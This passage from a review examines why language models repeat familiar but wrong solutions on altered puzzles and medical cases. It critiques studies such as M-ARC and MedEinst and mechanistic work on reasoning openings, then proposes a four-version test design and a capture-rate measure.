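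Lethargy in someone on blood thinners normally suggests bleeding in the brain. This patient can't have a brain bleed or a stroke, and another EEG would be pointless. Nothing in the question suggests bleeding elsewhere, so there is no clear reason to reverse the warfarin, and the intended answer is to take more history. GPT-4o chose to reverse the warfarin with plasma and vitamin K, citing the lethargy and abnormal EEG as possible signs of bleeding in the skull.

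The answer to another question is less clear. A four-year-old boy has no left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. After a car accident, he has broken legs and a blood pressure of 55/30, measured on the right arm. o1 chose to measure it again on his forehead, which is impossible. The intended answer is to start maintenance fluids, and Kim and colleagues treat the reading as untrustworthy because of the amputation. But a blood pressure cuff goes around the upper arm, which the boy still has on his right side. If the reading is right, he is in shock and needs fluid much faster than a maintenance drip supplies it.

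Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. In the version of the study published in November 2025, Kim and colleagues report 52% for the best model, DeepSeek R1, and 48% for o1. They also measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by up to ten days, and counting how often the answers agreed. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 runs counts as 93% confident. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident. However, the researchers set the models to pick the most probable token where possible, which makes answers repeat even when the model is uncertain.

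Some newer reasoning models now perform about as well as the physicians. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75% and that four of the models did not differ significantly from the physicians. The questions had been online since early 2025, so some of these models may have seen them in training.

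Claude reliably gave the right answer to 11 of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. Shidara and colleagues suggest that such models may be less susceptible than people to the Einstellung effect. But choosing questions because the physicians missed them guarantees the physicians a low score, and choosing questions that Claude missed would have made the physicians look better.

M-ARC doesn't include ordinary versions of its questions for comparison. Three physicians voted on whether a medical graduate could reasonably answer each M-ARC question, which makes missing knowledge a less likely cause of the models' errors but can't rule it out.

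### Pairs of nearly identical patients

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used pairs of cases instead. Their 5,383 pairs cover 49 diseases and come from an earlier collection. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, had generated about 1.3 million artificial patients, each with a known disease, a list of symptoms and medical history, and a probability for each plausible diagnosis. Chen and colleagues turned some of these patients into pairs in four stages:

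1. They kept patients for whom the probabilities of the true disease and its strongest competitor differed by less than 0.5%.
2. A language model rewrote each patient's record as a first-person account. This is the control case, which corresponds to an original problem, not to a reworded control.
3. A model picked out the detail that best separated the true disease from the competitor and replaced it with a detail typical of the competitor. The rest of the case stayed the same.
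4. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case. The pair stayed in if at least two of them found that the evidence made the new diagnosis plausible and likely.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case he has had one himself, and the diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered case he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the intended diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. A model without special help diagnosed a pneumothorax in both cases.

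Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%. Chen and colleagues repaired or removed the rest. If the unreviewed pairs are faulty at the same rate, about 150 faulty pairs remain, too few to explain the results below. But the physicians rated whether the intended diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than making the diagnoses themselves. There is also no human score on MedEinst.

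### The Bias Trap Rate

The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate. If a model diagnoses $n$ control cases correctly, and gives $k$ of their altered twins the same diagnosis again, the rate is

$$R = \frac{k}{n}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on ten pairs and gets six of the controls right. On the altered twins of those six, it repeats the control's diagnosis for three, gives the correct new diagnosis for two, and names a third disease for one. Its Bias Trap Rate is 3/6, or 50%. The four pairs whose controls it misdiagnosed don't count. Unlike a capture rate, the measure doesn't require the model to solve a reworded control.

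The table shows results for seven of the 17 models and systems that Chen and colleagues compared with their own. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Controls diagnosed correctly | Altered twin: control's diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Altered twin: correct | Altered twin: another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
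| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily trapped. The last two columns make this less convincing. Claude and GPT-5 got the altered twins right equally often, and Claude has a lower Bias Trap Rate only because it named a third disease more often. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate in the table but was right on only 21% of the altered twins, so a low rate can simply mean that a model's wrong answers are scattered.

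### Missed, underweighted or explained away

To see how the errors arose, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 read the reasoning of three models and sort their failures into blindness, underthinking and overthinking. Blindness means missing the decisive evidence, as a model would in the chest pain case if it never mentioned the old clot. Underthinking means giving the evidence too little weight, for example by listing the clot and moving on. Overthinking means explaining the evidence away, for example by inventing a reason why the clot was compatible with a pneumothorax.

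For GPT-5's own errors, the shares are 35%, 43% and 22%. The study describes the last two as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 acknowledged the evidence, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors. Human experts checked some of the classifications and mostly agreed with them.

Chen and colleagues think strong expectations filter out the unexpected symptom, much as a chess player's first idea draws their attention to the squares that suit it. The 35% figure is only weak evidence for this, because GPT-5 could have mentioned a missing detail in the part of its trace that OpenAI hides. In most of the errors, GPT-5 did mention the decisive detail, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the 300 kg boat.

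### A template or a close call?

Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the results conflicts with the first stage of the construction. They describe the control as a typical case in which prior probability favours the right diagnosis, but they selected patients for whom the two diagnoses were almost equally probable. They write that this selection prevents a model from relying on prior probabilities alone.

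Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave a rule-based diagnostic program all of a patient's symptoms and history at once, then converted its scores into probabilities, so these probabilities aren't priors. The program could therefore hardly separate the two diseases in the selected patients, even with all the evidence. This may be why GPT-5 got barely half of the supposedly typical controls right.

A model that narrowed every case down to the right two diseases and then chose between them at random would get 50% of the controls right and have a Bias Trap Rate of 50%, close to GPT-5's figures, without having any template. But it would also diagnose the other half of the altered twins correctly, and GPT-5 got only 29% of them right. When GPT-5 chose one of the two diseases for an altered twin, it repeated the control's diagnosis 64% of the time. All the models in the table repeated the control's diagnosis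 more often than they gave the correct one, so random choice between the two diseases can't fully explain the results.

Poor discrimination could still produce this pattern. A model that always answers "pneumothorax" for sudden chest pain, because it hasn't learned what an old clot implies, would pass the control and fail the altered case. Its Bias Trap Rate on such pairs would be 100%, but this wouldn't be template capture, because the model couldn't solve the altered case however it was worded.

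Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated patients as if every disease had a rate of at least 10%, so that they would have enough patients with rare diseases. A model that favours common diseases, as a doctor would, could therefore lose points on these patients for a sensible guess.

A defender of MedEinst could reply that a tie in a rule-based program needn't look like a tie to a doctor or a language model. That seems right for the pair about the young man who has already had one collapsed lung. He looks like a typical case of another, and models probably have a template for it. For the other pairs, we would need to know whether the model can use the decisive detail. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by asking each model which of the two diseases a previous clot makes more likely, or by giving it the altered case in different words.

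### Models as writers and judges of the cases

Language models wrote the altered cases, and the three judges were also among the models tested. An edit that left the original diagnosis more likely than the new one would distort the results most, because a model that correctly kept the original would be counted as trapped.

When models edit a clinical question to change its answer, the edit often leaves the answer the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to change clinical questions just enough to change the answer. They failed in 672 of 900 attempts, and in 385 of these the edit didn't change the answer. Chen and colleagues had better safeguards, since their models had to take the new detail from a knowledge base and the judges could reject the result. But the judges, like the physicians, knew the intended diagnosis.

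If GPT-5 voted to approve an altered case and later gave it the old diagnosis, it could recognize why the new detail mattered when the new diagnosis was suggested. That would be some evidence for template capture, though weaker than the evidence from a reworded control. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

*MamaBench* (2026), a smaller set of 217 pairs about maternal and child health, uses nearly the same definition of the error. All of its cases went through clinical review, which removes one of these doubts.

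### An agent that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues also built a system, ECR-Agent, that makes a model check the evidence before it settles on a diagnosis. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes five diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings without reference to them.
2. It searches medical databases for findings that would separate the candidates.
3. For each candidate, it asks what else the patient should have, then looks for it in the case again.
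4. It scores each candidate. Matching findings raise the score, while conflicting and missing ones lower it.
5. It makes a final choice from the scores, its first impression and similar cases that it has solved before.

The system built up that experience by working through 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. The table shows the results with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. The last two columns are again calculated from the published figures.

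| System | Controls diagnosed correctly | Bias Trap Rate | Altered twin: correct | Altered twin: another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| With evidence checking | 55% | 38% | 36% | 26% |
| With evidence checking and experience | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

The share of pairs with both cases right rose from 12% to 24%. About 70% of that gain came from diagnosing more controls correctly. Evidence checking did help with the altered twins. Experience lowered the Bias Trap Rate further, but the share of correct diagnoses didn't rise, so the system was mostly exchanging one wrong diagnosis for another. The comparison is rough, because each version solved a different set of controls. It also favours the full system, the only model that had practised on cases from the same artificial source.

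The system got the altered chest pain case right, but its argument was poor. It treated a previous clot as ruling out a pneumothorax, even though a person can have both. It also counted the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung against that diagnosis, but the case doesn't mention any scan. If the true diagnosis had been a pneumothorax, the same argument would have led the system away from it.

### Premature closure in doctors and newer models

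Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) produced it experimentally in 58 medical students. Each student diagnosed 12 cases based on real patients, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding. In one case, a man with liver cirrhosis mentions that he once had prostate cancer, which might suggest that the cancer has returned.

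| Misleading finding | Mean accuracy | Errors that match the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

The students spent significantly less time on a case only when the misleading finding came first, which suggests that an early idea made them read the rest less carefully. They were also told to work quickly and told that first impressions are often correct, which probably strengthened the effect. The 33% isn't comparable with a Bias Trap Rate, because it includes cases that the students couldn't have solved anyway and because the misleading finding was added without changing the correct diagnosis.

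Recent models also give disproportionate weight to early findings. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on consultations with patients who have two diseases. When both diseases were equally severe, GPT-5.6 found the one whose symptoms opened the consultation about twice as often as the other, despite an instruction in the prompt not to stop at one diagnosis.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use the term premature closure differently in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. The errors may come from a habit of always picking an option, since ordinary exam questions nearly always have a right one. They don't show that a model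 has fixed on a particular diagnosis.

Warnings don't seem to help people much either. In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the student experiment, Norman (2026) finds little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces them. Al Essa and colleagues think knowledge matters more. They cite earlier experiments of their own in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* suggests that gaps in knowledge caused some of the errors that researchers have blamed on premature closure. Such gaps could also explain many of the models' errors on MedEinst. If so, teaching a model what an old blood clot implies might help more than telling it to keep an open mind.

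## How early steps commit a model to a solution

A model may repeat a familiar but wrong diagnosis because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it commits to the diagnosis before using that knowledge. Some researchers have looked for the causes of such errors by changing a model's partly written text, or the numbers inside the model, and observing the effect on the answer.

Most of these experiments concern the way a model's opening affects what it writes next. On an altered puzzle, a familiar opening could make the rest of the familiar solution more likely. If $F$ is such an opening and $N$ is any other, the chance of the old answer is

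$$P(\text{old}) = P(F)\,P(\text{old}\mid F) + P(N)\,P(\text{old}\mid N).$$

Suppose a model starts with the familiar opening 60% of the time on the puzzle about the farmer and the goat. It gives the old answer 90% of the time after that opening and 10% of the time after any other, or 58% of the time overall. This difference wouldn't prove that the opening causes the error, because a model that had already misread the puzzle would produce both the familiar opening and the old answer. To test whether the opening causes the error, a researcher has to choose the opening for the model.

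### Common tasks and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did much to develop the claim that familiar text influences a model's accuracy in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text.

When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 also correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form.

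GPT-4 did worse on the rare task, but it didn't fall back on the common one, which would have given 622.4 for the sum. The effect of probable answers is closer to template capture. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In one failure, it turned a remark about planning into a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

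Training for reasoning weakened these effects without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the standard tasks, but not when the tasks were made harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It also wrote more tokens for some rare tasks than for their common versions, even when it nearly always got the rare ones right.

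Li and colleagues, who compared OLMo 2's reasoning with its training text, conclude that written steps might make a model more dependent on familiar patterns. They base this on sums with unusual numbers or in base 2. With written steps, accuracy fell from 89.8% on ordinary sums to 39.3% on the unusual ones. Without steps, it fell from 33.3% to 11.3%. The fall was larger in percentage points with steps, but the model kept 44% of its accuracy with them and 34% without. The unusual sums are also harder in themselves, so these figures don't show that writing out steps made the model more dependent on familiar patterns.

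### Continuing from a good or bad opening

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, tested the effect of an opening directly. They used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with several small and medium-sized models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1:

1. For each problem, they collected four correct and four incorrect responses.
2. They cut each response off after the first 15% of its tokens.
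3. They gave the model this opening and let it write eight new continuations.

Accuracy fell by up to 27.5% when the opening came from an incorrect response, and rose by up to 20.2% when it came from a correct one. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2%.

The models wrote new continuations each time, so the early text did influence the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show what in the text was responsible. A bad opening could contain a poor plan or an arithmetic error that the model never rechecked. A good opening could contain part of the solution, which would help any solver. None of the problems was an altered version of a famous one, so a bad opening could not have led a model to the famous problem's answer.

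Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, controlled the opening more tightly. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the final answer outright, and put the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared and left the rest of the working unchanged. After each version, they added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the changed one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

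In this experiment, the models accepted a wrong number even though most of the surrounding work was correct. That is more like sticking to an earlier answer than applying a familiar method. The size of the effect also depends on the test. On a separate set of problems with faulty first steps, built by Liao and colleagues, the accuracy of eight models fell by at most 11.4%.

### A single word at the start

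A single word can change how a model reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, from May 2026, defines decision points as places where several continuations are possible and the preceding text gives too little reason to choose between them. In models trained on R1's outputs, starting with "Okay" or "Alright" usually led to long reasoning that revisited earlier steps, while starting with "To" tended to produce a short, direct solution.

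The most relevant test used addition in base 7, where digits run from 0 to 6. Forcing responses to start with text such as "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60%. In one example, a Llama model was asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it correctly worked out that the second digit was 4, but then answered 116. With "Okay" at the start, it correctly answered 146.

The wrong answer, 116, is what 66 and 50 add up to in ordinary arithmetic. The example therefore looks like template capture, with everyday addition as the original problem. The second attempt shows that the model could do the sum. But this is a single example, and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* doesn't report how many of the errors were ordinary sums.

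The same study suggests how training might produce premature commitment. The researchers trained small models on chains of equations that split into two branches, only one of which led to the required variable. The sample solutions began with the correct branch but didn't explain the choice. The models became very confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong, and as training continued, the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell. When the sample solutions explained the choice of branch, that chance stayed close to 100%. A list of river crossings that begins with the goat also leaves out the reason for the first move. A model that learns from such lists could learn the move without learning when it applies, but nobody has tested this on the river puzzle.

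The first word of a reasoning trace can have a lasting effect of its own, beyond its influence on the text that comes next. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* by changing the first word and keeping the next 199 tokens the same. When they replaced "Okay" or "Alright" with "To", the smallest model's remaining reasoning on school maths problems shrank from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419.

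Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first word still affected the model's predictions. At most positions, changing the word barely affected the probabilities of the next token. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. The researchers then blocked attention to the first word at such positions. Attention is the mechanism by which a model's computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. Blocking it reduced the difference in length between traces starting with "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

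This is good causal evidence that an early token can directly influence a model hundreds of tokens later. But the main effect was on the length of the reasoning, and changing the first word altered accuracy on the school maths problems by at most about three points. The effect may also be unusually strong in these models because their training data mixed solutions from DeepSeek V3, which reasons directly, with solutions from R1, which often backtracks. The first word could be switching the model between the two styles.

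### When the answer settles

Most answers seem to settle after the model's first few words. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence. On average, that sentence came nearer the middle of the trace than the end. A Gemma model often settled after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

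Before that point, gpt-oss-20b was sometimes confident in one or more other answers and then dropped them. Afterward, it often wrote as if it were checking its work, but it hardly ever changed its answer. It kept its answer 95% of the time when the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the later part of its traces, but only 61% of the time when they altered 20% of the numbers in the earlier part. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the second test the researchers also removed the later part, where the model might have corrected the damage.

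Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer, so their results don't show when a model settles on an old answer, which could happen as early as the first sentence. The results do make it plausible that a model can check such an answer at length without changing it.

### Recall and reasoning inside a model

Other researchers have looked for a difference inside the model between recalling an answer and working one out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied what happens just before a model starts its answer. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The method works as follows:

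1. Collect questions that need reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that need recall, such as trivia. For a large mixed test, GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question required.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the hidden state at the last token of each question.
3. Average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}.$$

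4. While the model works on a new question, add a multiple of this difference to its hidden states in one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha r.$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall. The difference would be (2, 0). Adding half of it to a question at (1, 2) would move the question to (2, 2), which is closer to the reasoning average on the first number and unchanged on the second. A negative $\alpha$ moves a question towards recall.

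The last step is the causal test. If the direction only reflected the topic of a question, adding it shouldn't improve the answers. Hong and colleagues used a positive $\alpha$ on reasoning questions and a negative one on recall questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly before and after they added the direction.

| Model | Mixed test, reasoning questions | School maths | Mixed test, recall questions |
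|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

The direction clearly affects performance, but the gains on school maths are small, and the researchers had tuned $\alpha$ on separate questions to get the best results. They also used base models, which haven't had further training to follow instructions, so some of the improvement could come from presenting answers better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short period of training helped much more by improving formatting than by improving reasoning. It also found that adding a fixed list of numbers couldn't restore reasoning after the researchers removed the features that supported it.

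Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that a direction of this kind in a small Qwen model separated maths questions from trivia with 99.75% accuracy, but a program that used only the words in the questions reached 96%. Separating the two groups is therefore weak evidence that a model has distinct modes of reasoning and recall. This objection doesn't apply to the causal test, which Nabi didn't repeat.

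Hong and colleagues also used school maths problems with new numbers. Moving the models towards recall reduced accuracy more on these than on the published problems, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the published ones. But the old method still works when only the numbers change, whereas an altered puzzle requires a different method. A model can reason a great deal while applying the wrong method, as o1 did when it used remainders on the chameleon puzzle. Pushing a model towards reasoning might only make it carry out the old solution more carefully.

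Researchers also disagree about where recall ends and reasoning begins. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to a model's parameters that makes the model recite much less of its training text. The edit mostly preserved logical reasoning without numbers, but it impaired both arithmetic and the recall of facts. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had counted maths problems as reasoning.

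The closest internal evidence comes from *Reason to Rote* (2025), which studies models that have memorised wrong answers to some addition problems but can still add. The first digit of the answer is critical to whether the model gives the memorised answer or the real sum. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model went back to calculating. A model that gives a memorised wrong answer may therefore still be able to calculate the right one, at least in this artificial case.

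### What researchers have tested on altered problems

The link between these mechanisms and altered puzzles is mostly inferred. None of the experiments with swapped openings, blocked attention or edited hidden states used a famous puzzle with a changed condition. The base 7 sums come closest. A direct test would start a model's answer to the goat puzzle with either "First, the farmer takes the goat across and returns" or "The boat holds both", and compare how often the model then gave the original puzzle's answer.

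The evidence from altered puzzles is mostly correlational. Models do worse on altered riddles when they can recite the originals, and traces that end in wrong answers become more like the original solution as they go on. But Jang and colleagues intervened by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, which considerably improved its score on altered competition problems. This supports the idea that additional text can do harm. It also suggests that at least some of the commitment must have come after the opening, because cutting the reasoning short shouldn't have helped so much if the opening had already committed the model to the old solution.

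Early steps don't explain every case. Models preferred "walk" to "drive" for the car wash even when they had to answer at once, before writing anything, so the prompt alone was enough to mislead them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a correct early step on the 300 kg boat problem by adding up the weights, but still returned to the old method.

### How the causes compare with those in people

An early idea can shape what both people and models do next. In chess, the familiar mate seems to draw the player's eyes to the squares that support it. A model has no gaze to direct, and the whole prompt normally remains available at every step, including the sentence about the boat that holds both, although the model may give that sentence little weight. But the text a model writes becomes part of its input, so an idea it rejects stays there, whereas a chess player can drop an idea without leaving a trace on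 the board.

The two accounts use "attention" in different senses, so they are less alike than they sound. Liu and colleagues blocked a model's access to one word of its own reasoning, while the chess researchers measured where people looked. To test the chess explanation in a model, researchers would have to strengthen its attention to the changed detail in an altered puzzle and see whether the answer improved.

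Mental sets also form differently in people and models. Luchins's participants practised a rule within an hour, while a model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its own correct answers, is more like practice, but it also happens long before the conversation in which the error appears.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) examines another human bias, in which people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is final. Models also responded to this difference, but not reliably in the way people do, and the paper warns against treating such responses as evidence of a human mechanism. Likewise, if a forced opening controlled how often models gave old answers, that would explain the error in models but not the Einstellung effect in people.

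## How to test for template capture

None of the experiments described so far rules out every explanation for an old answer besides template capture, but most include a control that a better test could use.

| Experiment | Source of the set | Does the old method still work? | Control | Human data | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luchins, water jars | Five practice problems | Yes on critical problems, no on the extinction problem | Untrained group, same problems | Yes | Practice causes the set |
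| Bilalić and colleagues, chess | Years of play | Yes, but it takes longer | Same position with the familiar mate blocked | Yes | A familiar solution hides one the player can find |
| Alavi Naeini and colleagues, quiz walls | Misleading clues | No | Groups shuffled between walls | Yes | Red herrings lower scores |
| *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, sums | Harder sums in the prompt | Yes | Shortcut sums alone | No | Very little, given the faulty answer key |
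| Ye, scheduling agents | Earlier turns of the session | No | Sessions without a change | No | Some agents keep calling tools that have stopped working |
| Malek and colleagues, trivial puzzles | Training | Usually not | Reworded control | No | Inability doesn't explain all the failures |
| Yan and colleagues, school problems | Training | Usually not | Instruction to take the wording literally | No | One assurance doesn't remove the error |
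| Jang and colleagues, altered puzzles and mathematics | Training | Usually not | Separate score for traces that register the condition | No | Models override conditions they have registered |
| Fascendini and colleagues, riddles | Training | Usually not | Test of how well each model recalls each riddle | Yes | Models do worse on altered versions of riddles they know well |
| Kim and colleagues, M-ARC | Medical training text | No | None | Five physicians | How often models miss an unusual detail, but not why |
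| Chen and colleagues, MedEinst | Medical training text | No | Matching case with the original diagnosis | No scores | Models repeat a diagnosis after the evidence changes |

Luchins and the chess researchers have the most convincing controls, because Luchins changed only the practice and the chess researchers moved only one bishop. Researchers who test language models on famous puzzles have to compare different versions of each puzzle.

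### Four versions of each puzzle

In the boat problem that misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg have to cross a river with 20 kg of supplies, and the task is to find the minimum number of crossings. A full test would use four versions of this problem.

| Version | Limit | Correct answer | What a correct answer rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | The boat carries 100 kg | 9 | The model can't solve the familiar puzzle |
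| Altered problem | The boat carries 300 kg | 1 | Template capture on this attempt |
| Reworded control | The same people and luggage take a lift that carries 300 kg | 1 | The model can't do the reasoning |
| Harmless edit | The boat carries 105 kg | 9 | Any small change to the puzzle confuses the model |

The harmless edit changes the boat's capacity, as the altered problem does, but leaves the old answer correct. All the weights are multiples of 10 kg, so a boat that carries 105 kg can take the same loads as one that carries 100 kg. If a model solves this version, the original and the control but answers nine for the 300 kg boat, its error is probably specific to the altered puzzle.

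The model may still have overlooked the new limit, taken it for a typing error, or noticed it and carried on with the old method. All three count as template capture, so the four versions don't need to separate them. Telling the model to take the wording literally, as Yan and colleagues did, gives some evidence about whether it assumed a typing error. A recall test like the one for the riddles can show whether it has memorized the original.

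Adding a reworded version of the original would help to separate the effect of memory from that of clearer wording.

### The capture rate

To count as capture, an old answer has to come from a model that can solve both the original and the reworded control. The capture rate is therefore

$$\frac{\text{sets with original right, control right and old answer to the altered problem}}{\text{sets with original right and control right}}.$$

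Suppose a model attempts 100 sets and gets both the original and the control right in 80 of them. In 20 of those 80, it gives the old answer to the altered problem, so its capture rate is 20/80, or 25%. With only 80 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 36%, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

The Bias Trap Rate for medical diagnoses is similar but doesn't require a reworded control, so it also counts models that can't use the decisive detail.

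A plain accuracy gap can overstate or understate capture. Suppose the model in our example solves the altered problem in the other 60 of the 80 sets. In the 20 sets outside those 80, suppose it fails the original, which is too hard for it, but solves the easy altered problem. It then solves 80 originals and 80 altered problems, so the gap is zero even though the capture rate is 25%. This could have happened with o3, which did about equally well on the originals and the trivial versions in Malek and colleagues' set of 64 puzzles.

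A model might solve 80 original problems but only 50 altered ones, and fail the control whenever it fails the altered problem. The gap is then 30 points, but the capture rate is zero, because the model has never shown that it can do the reasoning that the failed problems require.

The capture rate also misses some cases of capture. Claude's answer of five crossings for the 300 kg boat came from the old method but wasn't the old answer. Researchers should therefore report other wrong answers separately and read some of the traces behind them.

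Accuracy on the harmless edits should be reported with the capture rate. If the model also gets 20 of these edits wrong in the same 80 sets, changing an unimportant detail causes about as many errors as changing the decisive one, and the 25% capture rate is weak evidence of capture.

### Why yes/no puzzles are poor tests

In the altered chameleon puzzle, the correct answer is yes and the old answer is no, so every wrong answer matches the old one, whatever caused it. A model that was never trained on the original puzzle and answers the altered one at random will seem captured half the time.

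A better question would ask for the smallest number of meetings after which all the chameleons can be the same colour, or "impossible" if they never can. With 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, the answer is 15, because 30 chameleons have to change and each meeting adds at most two maroon ones. Template capture would produce the old answer, "impossible", while an arithmetic mistake would probably produce a wrong number.

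Multiple-choice questions have a milder form of the same problem, and the options can hide errors. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same atmospheric science problems with and without four options (*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*). Without the options, the models had to write a program that computed the answer. Scores were 12 to 39 percentage points higher with the options, even after a correction for guessing. Models often calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, which could be the correct one.

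Answer options make marking easier. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their more open-ended puzzles to limit the possible answers, for instance by offering three candidates. A question with a single numerical answer is also easy to mark, and it doesn't give the model options to choose from.

### Instability under harmless changes

A model can fail a slightly changed problem even when the familiar method still works. The best-known example is the Alice in Wonderland problem, which first appeared in 2024. The solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. If she has four brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters.

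In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below. GPT-4 attempted each of four variations 60 times with each type of prompt. It averaged 48%, but was almost always wrong on one variation and almost always right on another.

This is instability, not template capture, because every variation requires the same method and so no old solution has stopped working. But if a researcher had happened to use the variation GPT-4 did best on as the original and the one it did worst on as the altered problem, the result would have looked like capture. The test includes a harmless edit to catch this mistake.

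Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote control questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the main problem did well on these, so they could handle the family relations and the arithmetic separately. But the controls are easier because none requires the model to recognize that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which makes them weaker than a reworded control that keeps the full logic of the problem.

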